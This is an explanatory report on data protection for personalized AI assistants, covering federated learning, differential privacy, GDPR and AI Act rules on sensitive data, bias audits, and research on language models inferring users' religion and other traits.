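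At the start of a round, the server sends the current adapter for a shared reward model to a sample of phones, say 1,000. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's choices, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get its update.

The phone then clips the update, which means limiting its length (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). For an update Δ and a limit C, called the clipping norm, the rule is

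Δ → Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

If the maximum update length, C, is 1, the phone divides an update of length 4 by four and leaves an update of length 0.5 unchanged. This prevents any single user from moving the shared model very far, by accident or on purpose.

Secure aggregation then lets the server add up the updates without reading any of them. Suppose one phone has to send 3 and another has to send 5. The phones share a random number, 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35. It can't recover the original number from either one alone, but they add up to 8, the correct total. Real systems use many of these random numbers, called masks, per phone and can remove the masks of phones that lose their connection.

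Finally, the server divides the total by 1,000 and adds this average to the shared adapter. The company sees the combined change from all 1,000 people but not what any one of them chose.

Adapters make this practical by reducing how much data each phone sends. Each phone sends 17 MB per round, so 1,000 phones send 17 GB. Training all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model would require each phone to send 6 GB per round. Training also uses the phone's power and usually takes more memory than answering a question.

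Keeping data on people's phones doesn't make averaging any fairer to minorities. *APPA* (2026) describes a federated system that tries to correct this by giving more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. Its tests used opinion survey questions and three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. In the best case, the worst-served group did 28% better than under plain averaging. In most configurations, the model also served people better overall than one trained only for whichever group was worst off.

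In *APPA*, each participant is a group that contributes a reward but keeps its raw choices. An association of mosques could participate because it knows its own members. A company whose users have no such association would still need to find out which group each user belongs to.

### What an update can reveal

An update depends on what the user wrote and chose, even though it contains no sentences. The Spanish authority's document warns that an attacker can infer sensitive information from gradients (the direction and size of the changes calculated in training) or from updated weights. An attacker may also be able to tell whether particular data were used in training (membership inference). In experiments, researchers have reconstructed recognisable images and passages of text from gradients, most easily when an update came from only a few examples. A phone that trains on three choices about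 meals before dawn produces this kind of update.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing her update on its own, as long as the server follows the rules and enough real people take part. If a dishonest company filled a round with 999 of its own phones, it could subtract their updates from the total and recover hers. The RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from a unit of the British government, advises developers to assess what attackers could learn from gradients, changes in the model over time and a single participant's update. It adds that the finished model's output can still reveal personal information, and suggests adding differential privacy.

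### The arithmetic of differential privacy

In federated training, differential privacy has to cover everything that one user contributes. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in whether they include one particular user. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The factor e^ε limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. The term δ allows a small exception to that limit, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of participants.

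Suppose that only people who fast help train an adapter, so taking part reveals a religious practice. Before studying the finished adapter, someone estimates a 4% chance that a certain user took part. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means the adapter can multiply the odds by at most 2.72, which could raise that estimate to 10%. An ε of 5 allows a factor of 148, which could raise it to 86%. These are upper limits, and most real attacks achieve much less.

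The system gets such a guarantee by adding random noise to the sum of the clipped updates. The noise has a standard deviation of zC in each coordinate, where z is the noise multiplier. Averaging over n participants reduces the standard deviation to zC/n. If z and C are both 1, the standard deviation per coordinate is 0.02 with 50 participants and 0.00002 with 50,000.

Noise accumulates across an adapter's many coordinates, even though both figures look small. An adapter for a single matrix has 65,536 coordinates, so the typical length of the noise across all of them is √65,536, or 256, times the noise in one. The averaged update has a length of at most 1.

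| Participants | Noise per coordinate | Typical length of all the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | 0.064 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

With 50 participants, the noise is five times as long as the longest possible update. If a tenth of the fasting users agreed to take part, there would be 400 participants, and the noise would still be more than half as long as that update. If the adapter covers all 128 matrices, the noise is about 11 times longer in every row. The comparison is somewhat pessimistic because much of the noise changes weights that barely affect the answers, and some of it cancels out over many rounds.

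Every extra round weakens the privacy guarantee. One round with a noise multiplier of 1 gives an ε of about 4.4 when δ is one in 100,000. Ten rounds with the same people give an ε of about 18, which is hardly any protection. To bring it back to 4.4, the developer would need about 3.2 times as much noise. Choosing a secret random sample of users for each round helps, but it helps small groups less, because a sample of 1,000 is 1% of the assistant's users but 25% of those who fast.

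Training with more people doesn't make a small group's updates easier to distinguish from the noise. If m of the n participants have updates of length 1 that all point the same way, their contribution to the average has length m/n. The noise has length 256/n, so the ratio of contribution to noise is m/256, which doesn't depend on n. That ratio is about 16 for all 4,000 fasting users, but only 0.16 for a congregation of 40.

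Clipping can make this worse. A shared model that fits the majority needs larger corrections for people who fast, so their phones tend to produce longer updates. If the clipping limit is 1, an update of length 4 loses three-quarters of its length, while a majority user's update of length 0.5 loses nothing. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. In one test, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black people than for white people, and private training widened the gap. Small religious groups have good reason to want strong noise, even though it reduces accuracy most for them.

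The source of the noise also matters. If the server adds it, users have to trust the server. If each phone adds enough to protect its owner without help from the others, the noise in the average is 0.0045 for 50,000 participants, more than 200 times as much as when the server adds it. Secure aggregation can avoid both problems by having each phone add a small share of the noise before masking its update. The total then contains the right amount of noise, and the server never receives one without it.

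### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so a company might hope that data on a customer's phone are outside the regulation altogether. The exemption covers a user who keeps notes about her own fast, or lets her phone learn from them, and a user who keeps a record of her father's tablets for his care. Local storage therefore helps carers, who under a strict consent rule would have to repeat a relative's details every week.

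The exemption for personal activities does not cover companies that provide the means of processing the data (Recital 18). The Court of Justice also reads the exemption narrowly. In 2018 it held that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland were not engaged in a purely personal activity when they took notes on people they visited while preaching from door to door (C-25/17). A user who shared her adapter, which contained her father's details, with the members of a large religious group might lose the exemption too.

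### Who answers for processing on a phone

Running a model locally is still processing, because the GDPR's definition does not depend on who owns the computer or where it is. But local processing can change who the controller is.

At one extreme, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download and receives no data back is in much the same position as the maker of a word processor, whom nobody treats as the controller of customers' letters. At the other, an app studies the user's choices in the background and sends updates to improve the company's next product. That company decides why and how the phone processes the user's data, so it is the controller.

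The company can still have that role even if it never sees the data. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for its members' notes because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to the notes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) draw the same conclusion from a ruling on Facebook fan pages.

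For federated training, the company probably needs an Article 9 exception for what happens on the phone as well as for anything that reaches its server. In practice, that means asking for explicit consent. The need for an exception is less clear if the personalization serves only the user. The company's argument is strongest when the feature stays off until the user turns it on, she can inspect and delete what the phone has learned, and nothing returns to the company. In its 2021 guidelines on connected cars, the European Data Protection Board encouraged manufacturers to process data inside the vehicle where possible.

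Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known as the cookie rule, also requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it, whether or not that information is personal data. Consent is not required for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. A local memory that a user has turned on fits this exception fairly well, but fetching an update from her phone to train a future model does not. The Digital Omnibus may change the cookie rule, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the member states want somewhat fewer consent banners.

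### Comments sent to Deloitte

Whether an update is personal data depends partly on who holds it. The leading case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation, and invited them to comment. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB replied that Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

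The Court of Justice decided the appeal, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (C-413/23 P), in September 2025 under a regulation for EU institutions that defines personal data as the GDPR does. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) explains that the Court considered personal opinions to be closely linked to the people who express them. But the Court also held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. The Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) reports that they would not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither reverse the coding nor identify the people who expressed the opinions by other means, such as cross-checking against other information.

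The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their data. That duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so the Court assessed it from the position of the SRB, which knew who had written each comment. According to the journal eucrim, the Court sent the case back to the General Court to examine a separate argument about good administration.

A user's choice between two answers is also an opinion, so by this reasoning her choices are closely linked to her. If her update reaches the company unmasked through her account, it is personal data for the company. Secure aggregation gives the company a much better argument that the update is not personal data, since a masked update looks like random numbers and the company may have no realistic way to remove the mask. The company must still tell her beforehand what her phone will send and to whom.

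### The Board's conditions for anonymity

The Board's anonymisation guidelines apply the same approach in more detail. They are a July 2026 draft, open for public comment until 30 October according to the EDPB's consultation page, so the final version may differ. An organisation has to consider the means that it, or anyone likely to receive the data, is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

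Under the guidelines, a company using federated learning could not make the updates anonymous by hiring a cloud provider to add them up, because a contractor that works on a controller's instructions has to treat the data as the controller would. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* finds this striking, since the SRB case concerned data sent to such a contractor, although the Court could not take that into account. The company also couldn't rely on having no intention of identifying anyone, because the Board warns that motives are hard to prove and may change. A contractual promise not to look at the data would not be enough without technical protection.

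Totals can be personal data too. In one of the Board's examples, six engineers earn a total of €550,000 and five of them earn a total of €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. A company could try the same subtraction with totals from two groups of phones that differ by one user, although if the totals were of model updates, it would also have to allow for changes in the model between rounds. Differential privacy is meant to defeat this kind of comparison.

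The guidelines include a test that closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. To find out whether a result relates to a particular person, an organisation can produce it once with her record and once without. If both versions support the same inference about her, the inference comes from knowledge about people in general. Suppose the shared adapter predicts that a user wants meals before dawn, and predicts it equally well after the company retrains it without her choices. The prediction is personal data about her once someone makes it, but that doesn't make the adapter personal data about her. Strong differential privacy makes the two adapters nearly indistinguishable, but an ε of 18 provides almost no such guarantee.

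Even if anonymisation succeeds, Article 9 still applies to the steps leading to it. Under the guidelines, anonymising special-category data is itself processing that needs an Article 9 exception. An organisation may normally rely on the exception it already has if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A user's consent to a memory used to plan her meals would therefore not cover anonymising her choices to train the company's next model.

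### Do model weights contain personal data?

Since before personal adapters became a practical question, European authorities have disagreed about whether large language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner and the Danish authority say they do not, because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships and probabilities. The Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report, which can draw on thousands of people's answers without being personal data about any of them.

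Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply that the form in which a computer stores information is legally irrelevant. A JPEG photograph can be personal data even though nobody can see a face in the file's raw contents. They cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. They argue that if someone can extract personal data from a model, then downloading, storing or further training that model also counts as processing personal data.

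The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) takes a position between the two but closer to that of Nolte and colleagues. The Board accepted that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and held that authorities must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting data about anyone in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, is insignificant. Evidence of anonymity can include differential privacy during training and tests against known attacks. The Board left Article 9 out of its analysis, so the opinion does not settle when weights count as data about religion.

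The dispute is easier to resolve for a personal adapter than for a general model. The Board says that a model trained on one person's recordings to imitate their voice cannot be anonymous. An adapter trained on one user's choices imitates her preferences in much the same way. The comparison with a statistical report also fails, since the adapter uses only one person's data. While the adapter stays on her phone, its status as personal data may not matter much to the company. But if the phone copies it to the company's cloud backup, the company is storing her personal data, possibly including data about her religion. Encrypting the backup with a key that only she has would reduce the risk considerably.

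A shared adapter trained across 50,000 phones, with secure aggregation and a low ε, is much more likely to qualify as anonymous, but a company that sends it to every user should still expect a demanding assessment. The Board distinguishes between models that only employees can use and those open to the public, and anyone with the app could copy this adapter and attack it indefinitely.

Membership inference is a particular danger for a group's adapter. The anonymisation guidelines give the example of someone who works out from supposedly anonymous data about a rowing club that Alex was in the original dataset, and so learns that Alex is a member. If only people who fast helped train an adapter, an attacker who learned that a user took part would also learn her religious practice, even without recovering any of her choices.

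### Choosing a group's adapter in private

Suppose the company trains 20 truly anonymous adapters on volunteers' answers, including one for people who fast. When a user's phone requests the fasting adapter, the server's log links her account to it, as Grindr's data linked its users to the app, even though the adapter contains nothing about her.

The phone can avoid this by downloading all 20 adapters and choosing one locally. The log then looks the same for every user, whether or not she fasts. She can pick from a menu on her phone, or the phone can test which adapter best predicts her earlier choices. At 17 MB each, the full set is about 340 MB, a reasonable size for one download over a home connection. A thousand adapters would need 17 GB, so this method suits a company that offers a limited number of versions. For larger collections, a cryptographic technique called private information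 retrieval lets the phone fetch a file without revealing to the server which one it requested, but this requires much more computation.

The user's choice of adapter must also stay private after she makes it. The phone should fetch new versions of all the adapters, not just the one she uses, and leave her choice out of crash reports and usage statistics. It also can't send the adapter's name to a model in a data centre, so her choice stays private only if the model itself runs on the phone.

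If her phone helped train only the fasting adapter, that would expose her again. The phone could instead send a masked update for each of the 20 adapters, with zeros for the 19 she doesn't use. Secure aggregation makes the zeros look like any other update, so the server can't tell which adapter she helped train. But her phone would then upload 340 MB per round instead of 17 MB. If the company limited each adapter to a single matrix, all 20 updates would total less than 3 MB, though the adapters could then learn less about what each group wants.

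## The case for collecting sensitive data to serve minorities fairly

If data about a user's fast stays on her phone, the company can't misuse it, but it also can't find out whether its assistant works less well for people who fast than for everyone else. Some legislators and researchers therefore want developers to be able to collect sensitive data openly, under strict controls, to benefit the groups concerned.

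Suppose 90% of the assistant's 100,000 users are satisfied with its answers about food and medicine. Those 90,000 might include only 2,000 of the 4,000 users who fast (50%) and 88,000 of the other 96,000 (91.7%). They could also include all of the fasting users, or none of them. Without knowing who fasts, the company can't tell which is true. It would also hardly notice if the gap closed, because raising satisfaction among fasting users from 50% to 91.7% would add only 1.7 points to the overall figure.

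Neglecting a minority can even raise average satisfaction. If 1,000 of the dissatisfied fasting users leave, overall satisfaction rises from 90% to 90.9%. The next reward model then learns from a user base in which 3% of people fast, down from 4%.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's 2024 AI Act originally addressed this problem only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The providers of these systems, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must look for harmful biases and correct them. Article 10(5) allowed them to process special-category data where strictly necessary for that task, subject to six conditions. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, so it would usually not have covered a general assistant that answers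 questions about tablets.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader rule, Article 4a, in a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus changes to the GDPR. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Members of Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Council gave final approval on 29 June and the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

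The adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) but extends the permission it contained to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The company behind the assistant can therefore use that permission. Recital 9 describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. That wording is meant to satisfy Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception that a company can use only if a law supports it. The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and has to tell users what it is doing, but it no longer needs their explicit consent for this purpose.

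The processing must be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, and that Parliament and the Council both raised the standard. The stricter test should limit how many people the company examines when it studies the fasting users. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about 400 people who fast, enough to measure their satisfaction to within about 5 percentage points, so labelling all 100,000 accounts would be hard to justify.

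For a system that is not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Bad advice about taking tablets clearly meets the health condition. The discrimination condition is of limited use here, because EU directives ban religious discrimination at work but not in consumer services generally. A company that wanted to study whether believers like its answers about life after death would therefore have to argue that poor answers harm a fundamental right.

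The company must also meet all six of the old conditions.

| Condition in Article 4a | What it would mean for an audit of the fasting users |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | The company has to consider invented test questions and anonymous surveys first |
| Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the assistant's memory cannot read the list |
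| Strict, documented control of access | A few authorised staff, bound to confidentiality, can see who fasts |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The company cannot send the list to an outside auditor |
| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The list does not survive the repair |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | A regulator can check the company's justification |

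Article 4a(2) creates no duty to look for bias in these other systems, so a company that would rather not know about the 50% can choose not to look.

### Correcting a bias and tailoring an answer

Article 4a does not mention personalization, but its conditions separate personalization fairly clearly from bias correction. The company may use the fact that a user fasts to find out that the assistant fails people like her and then change the assistant, but it may not keep that fact to decide what to tell her next week. The limits on re-use prevent the company from copying the audit list into the assistant's memory, and because the company must delete the list, the corrected assistant has to work without it.

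Some corrections meet that requirement easily. The company could train the assistant, for example with the max-min method, to give everyone advice on tablets that also covers people who fast. While measuring and training, it would need to know who fasts, but it would not need to know afterwards. But when users want incompatible answers, no shared model can satisfy them all.

A group-conditioned reward model is a harder case. Its supporters can argue that pooling the groups causes the bias, so separating them corrects it. Article 4a covers models as well as finished systems and doesn't prescribe a technique. Treating everyone alike can also be discrimination, since EU equality law requires an objective justification for treating people in different situations the same way. If the company deletes the labels after training, the reward model might contain no personal data, though the company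 would have to test that.

However, the company needs a group label again when it decides which users get the fasting version. It would need each user's label for as long as that person uses the assistant, so the correction would never end and there would be no point at which to delete the data. The first condition is also an obstacle at the training stage, because if 300 consenting volunteers can supply anonymous averages good enough to train the model, the company can't easily show that it needs its customers' data too.

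The better reading is that Article 4a could allow a company to train such a model when volunteers cannot supply the data it needs, but not to assign users to groups afterwards. To do that, the company would still need explicit consent or a menu from which users choose for themselves. No court has yet ruled on this, and a company relying on the more generous reading would take a considerable risk.

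### The regulators' opinion and the missing guidelines

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI on 20 January 2026 (Pingen, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). They accepted that undetected bias endangers more than the individuals whose data a system uses (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). They also supported extending the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems. But they wanted the law to define the permitted cases narrowly, to prevent abuse (Abreu Advogados, *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). According to a summary published by Mondaq, they would let a company use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary and the possible harm from bias is sufficiently serious.

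The legislators adopted the first of those limits but only partly adopted the second, because the final text lists kinds of harm without saying how serious the harm must be. For example, it doesn't distinguish between a bias that makes advice on taking tablets slightly less convenient and one that leads people to skip doses, since both affect health.

Groups outside the institutions were divided over the new permission. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the technology industry association CCIA Europe welcomed it, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned that it would cover all AI systems. The Standing Committee of European Doctors asked for it to apply only where strictly necessary.

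EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from civil society groups, objects to the final text even with its safeguards. It predicts that the text will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development instead of an exception. It also argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection for such detailed data, because AI tools can now re-identify people easily. Chat records seem especially exposed, since a user's messages may name her children, street and employer even after the company has replaced her account name with a code.

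EDRi also points out that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems that are not high-risk, because these escape most of the AI Act's requirements. Data protection authorities can still demand the company's written reasons under the GDPR, but they usually have to learn of a problem first, and their cases can take years. The worry about normalisation has some force for personalized assistants in particular. A company that releases a new model every few months could ask for fresh labels each time to check for bias, and end up with an almost continuous record of who fasts.

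Companies hoped official guidance would settle questions like these. The Commission and the Board are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In November 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026, an official was promising a consultation draft within months, without waiting for Parliament and the Council to finish amending the law (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a first draft "could come soon" and that the final version might follow by the end of the year.

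### Panels, third parties and invented users

A company may be able to audit its assistant without holding a list of customers who fast, and the first condition of Article 4a requires it to consider some ways of doing so.

The simplest option is a voluntary panel. Four hundred fasting users who give explicit consent and rate the assistant's answers would provide the same precision as the random sample of 10,000 accounts. But volunteers choose themselves, which can bias the results. If satisfied users are twice as likely to join as dissatisfied ones, a group with a true satisfaction rate of 50% will appear to have a rate of 67%, and a bigger panel won't reduce the error. Recruiting through mosques instead of the app would reach some people who have stopped using the assistant, but it would miss people who fast privately.

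Alternatively, an independent body could hold the labels, as Veale and Binns suggested in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017). A university, for example, could ask users directly whether they fast and obtain their explicit consent. The company would send the university satisfaction ratings for all 100,000 accounts, because a request for only the participants' ratings would reveal who had joined. The university would match the ratings to the users' answers and return only two averages, one for people who fast and one for everyone else. The company would learn that the average for people who fast is 50% without learning whose ratings it includes.

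The arrangement has to run in that direction because of the fourth condition, which bars a company that gathers labels under Article 4a from giving other parties access to them. The company therefore can't build the list and then hand it to the university for safekeeping. The university can't easily rely on Article 4a either if it neither develops nor uses the assistant. The rule keeps users' data from being passed around, but it also leaves the company to audit itself unless users consent to a different arrangement.

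Cryptography can reduce the trust that such a scheme requires. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) showed how to check a model for fairness, and train a fairer one, while users' sensitive traits stay encrypted. The masked totals used in federated learning would also be enough for a simple audit. Each phone could send two numbers: the first is 1 if its owner fasts, and the second is 1 if she fasts and is satisfied. The server would learn only the totals, 4,000 and 2,000, which show that half of the users who fast are satisfied. Collecting the answers would still require users' consent.

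Synthetic data avoid the problem of consent because they describe no real person. The company could write 500 questions about food and medicine, add "I am fasting" to one copy of each, and have a pharmacist compare the answers. This would test whether the assistant can help when told about the fast, but not whether it helps in practice, because real users often forget to mention the fast, and the ordinary answer fails them. The company could use a language model to imitate such users, but it would then be measuring the satisfaction of simulated users.

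### Audits that guess who belongs to the group

The company could also use messages, names or neighbourhoods to guess who fasts, then compare satisfaction between the guessed groups. This needs nobody's cooperation, but when the group is small, even fairly accurate guesses can give a very misleading result.

Suppose a classifier correctly flags 80% of the people who fast, or 3,200 users, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, or 4,800. Only 40% of the 8,000 flagged users fast. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with satisfaction, 1,600 of the first group and 4,400 of the second are satisfied, so the audit reports

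(1,600 + 4,400) / 8,000 = 75%

The true figure is 50%. The gap between flagged and unflagged users is about 16 points, but the real gap between people who fast and people who don't is almost 42.

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards from 75% to 50%. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to satisfaction, which is doubtful here. The classifier probably detects users who mention meals before dawn, and mentioning those meals also helps the assistant give them better answers. If 60% of the detected users are satisfied but only 10% of the 800 missed users are, the true figure is still 50%, while the corrected estimate is about 61%. The audit would then miss the users with the worst experience because they don't mention the meals that both the classifier and the assistant rely on.

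Guessing applicants' race from where they live can also make racial disparities look larger than they are. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) tested how well auditors can measure disparities this way, using American mortgage applications. Assigning each person to a group once their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a cut-off generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off. One plausible reason is that neighbourhood is related to lending decisions in ways that have nothing to do with an applicant's own race. Counting each person partly in each group, according to the probabilities, tended to understate the disparity instead.

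An audit based on guessed labels can give a useful warning, but the size of the gap it reports deserves little confidence unless someone has checked the guesses against what users say about themselves. Article 9 still applies, because guessed labels on accounts are special-category data too, as in the Austrian Post case, so the company needs Article 4a or another exception. To estimate the classifier's error rates, the company also needs some users to say truthfully whether they fast. Once it has recruited those users, it can ask them directly whether the answers they received were good.

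## Can a model be kept from inferring sensitive traits?

An auditor who runs a classifier to find people who fast is deliberately inferring a trait, but a language model may also infer a user's religion or health from their messages without being asked. If developers can prevent this, a ban on inferring sensitive traits is a demanding engineering standard. If they can't, either the ban forbids assistants that read long conversations, or courts have to treat it as a limit on what companies record and how they use it.

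### Guesses from ordinary text

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of whether language models can infer personal traits from text. They spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand with each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then had nine models guess these traits from the writers' comments. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. In one example modelled on the data, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

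Article 9 lists none of those eight attributes. The accuracy figure covers only attributes that a human reader could label with reasonable confidence, so it leaves out people whose comments contained no clue.

Article 9 lists political opinions. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts on subjects other than politics and asked whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. Random guessing would score 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.61 from a user's comments in a single Reddit forum. When Lee and colleagues combined its most confident guesses about each user, it scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site Debate.org. The Reddit users were all popular contributors to partisan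 forums, so they were probably easier to place than most people.

Chat logs are closer to the data an assistant's developer holds. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described their own age, sex, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess users' traits from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country (compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common group), 0.76 for gender (compared with 0.52) and 0.51 for age (compared with 0.23). Many errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it placed no user over 45 in the right age group.

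Zaman and Garimella also tested how well the model could infer religion for 212 of the Indian users, and it scored 0.71. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71 if these users had the same mix. Predictions from the users' YouTube searches scored higher, at 0.83.

A single conversation reveals much less. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a recent open-weight model, on PRISM, a set of 8,011 real chatbot conversations with people who had reported their own traits. They asked the model to guess those traits with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It scored 0.59 for religion and 0.68 for ethnicity, slightly worse than naming the most common group every time (0.60 and 0.73). Stronger models would probably do better, but they would still be limited by the clues in the conversation.

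### How often a flag is right

A detector can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of an assistant's 100,000 users have a certain chronic illness. A detector flags 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of those who don't (its specificity). It therefore flags 4,000 of the 5,000 people who are ill and 9,500 of the 95,000 who are not, so the share of flags that are right is

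4,000 / (4,000 + 9,500) = 29.6%

The detector classifies 89.5% of all users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly. A capable model can therefore be less accurate than a rule that always predicts the most common group. For 90% of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only about 440 healthy people, which requires a specificity of 99.5%.

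Longer histories make inference more reliable because evidence accumulates, as it did with the fasting user's choices. Flags in three separate conversations would raise the probability of illness to 96% if each gave independent evidence. In practice the probability rises more slowly, but a company that keeps years of chats can still infer much more than one that deletes each conversation.

If the company stored the flags, the 9,500 wrong ones would be special-category data too, since a false inference counts under the Meta judgment. An assistant that acted on the flags would give advice meant for the illness to more healthy people than ill people.

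### Reading traits from a model's activations

A model may also carry information about a user that never appears in its answers. As it reads text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, from which it works out the next word. Researchers test these for a trait with a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

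p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)))

The x values are the activations. Researchers fit the weights, w, on conversations with users whose trait they know. If the probe then predicts the trait in new conversations, the activations contain information about it.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real conversations with labelled users were hard to find, so they had language models play users with given traits. The best probes identified these traits correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

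The researchers then changed the model's activations by adding a multiple of a direction associated with one trait, and asked the model 30 questions per trait. In at least 93% of cases, GPT-4 correctly identified from the answers which trait they had set. After they set the user's social class to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before the change. Their dashboard showed users the model's current guesses about their traits and let users correct them.

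Garg (2026) weakened the first result in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same invented conversations, without using a language model. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, about as good as the probes. Because the role-played users displayed their traits so openly, the probes' accuracy can't establish that Llama had formed an internal representation of the users, though Garg points out that it may have. The steering experiment is better evidence that such activations affect answers, but it strongly altered the activations from outside, which differs from the model's normal operation.

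Real conversations gave weaker results. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two small models, using PRISM and a second set of chats. The best scores were around 0.4 across all groups and 0.7 when the probe chose between two groups of equal size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a January 2026 paper, looks for the individual neurons behind a model's guesses about its user, including guesses about religion. Its test has the model fill in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user, which forces a guess that the model might not make in an ordinary chat.

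### Answers that change without a request

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's implied identity changes a model's answers. They placed each PRISM conversation before factual questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. Llama 3 and Qwen3 responded differently to different groups on medicine, law, public benefits, politics and salaries, although nobody had asked for personalization. For some groups defined by age, religion or region, the difference was statistically significant on at least half of the questions in some of these areas.

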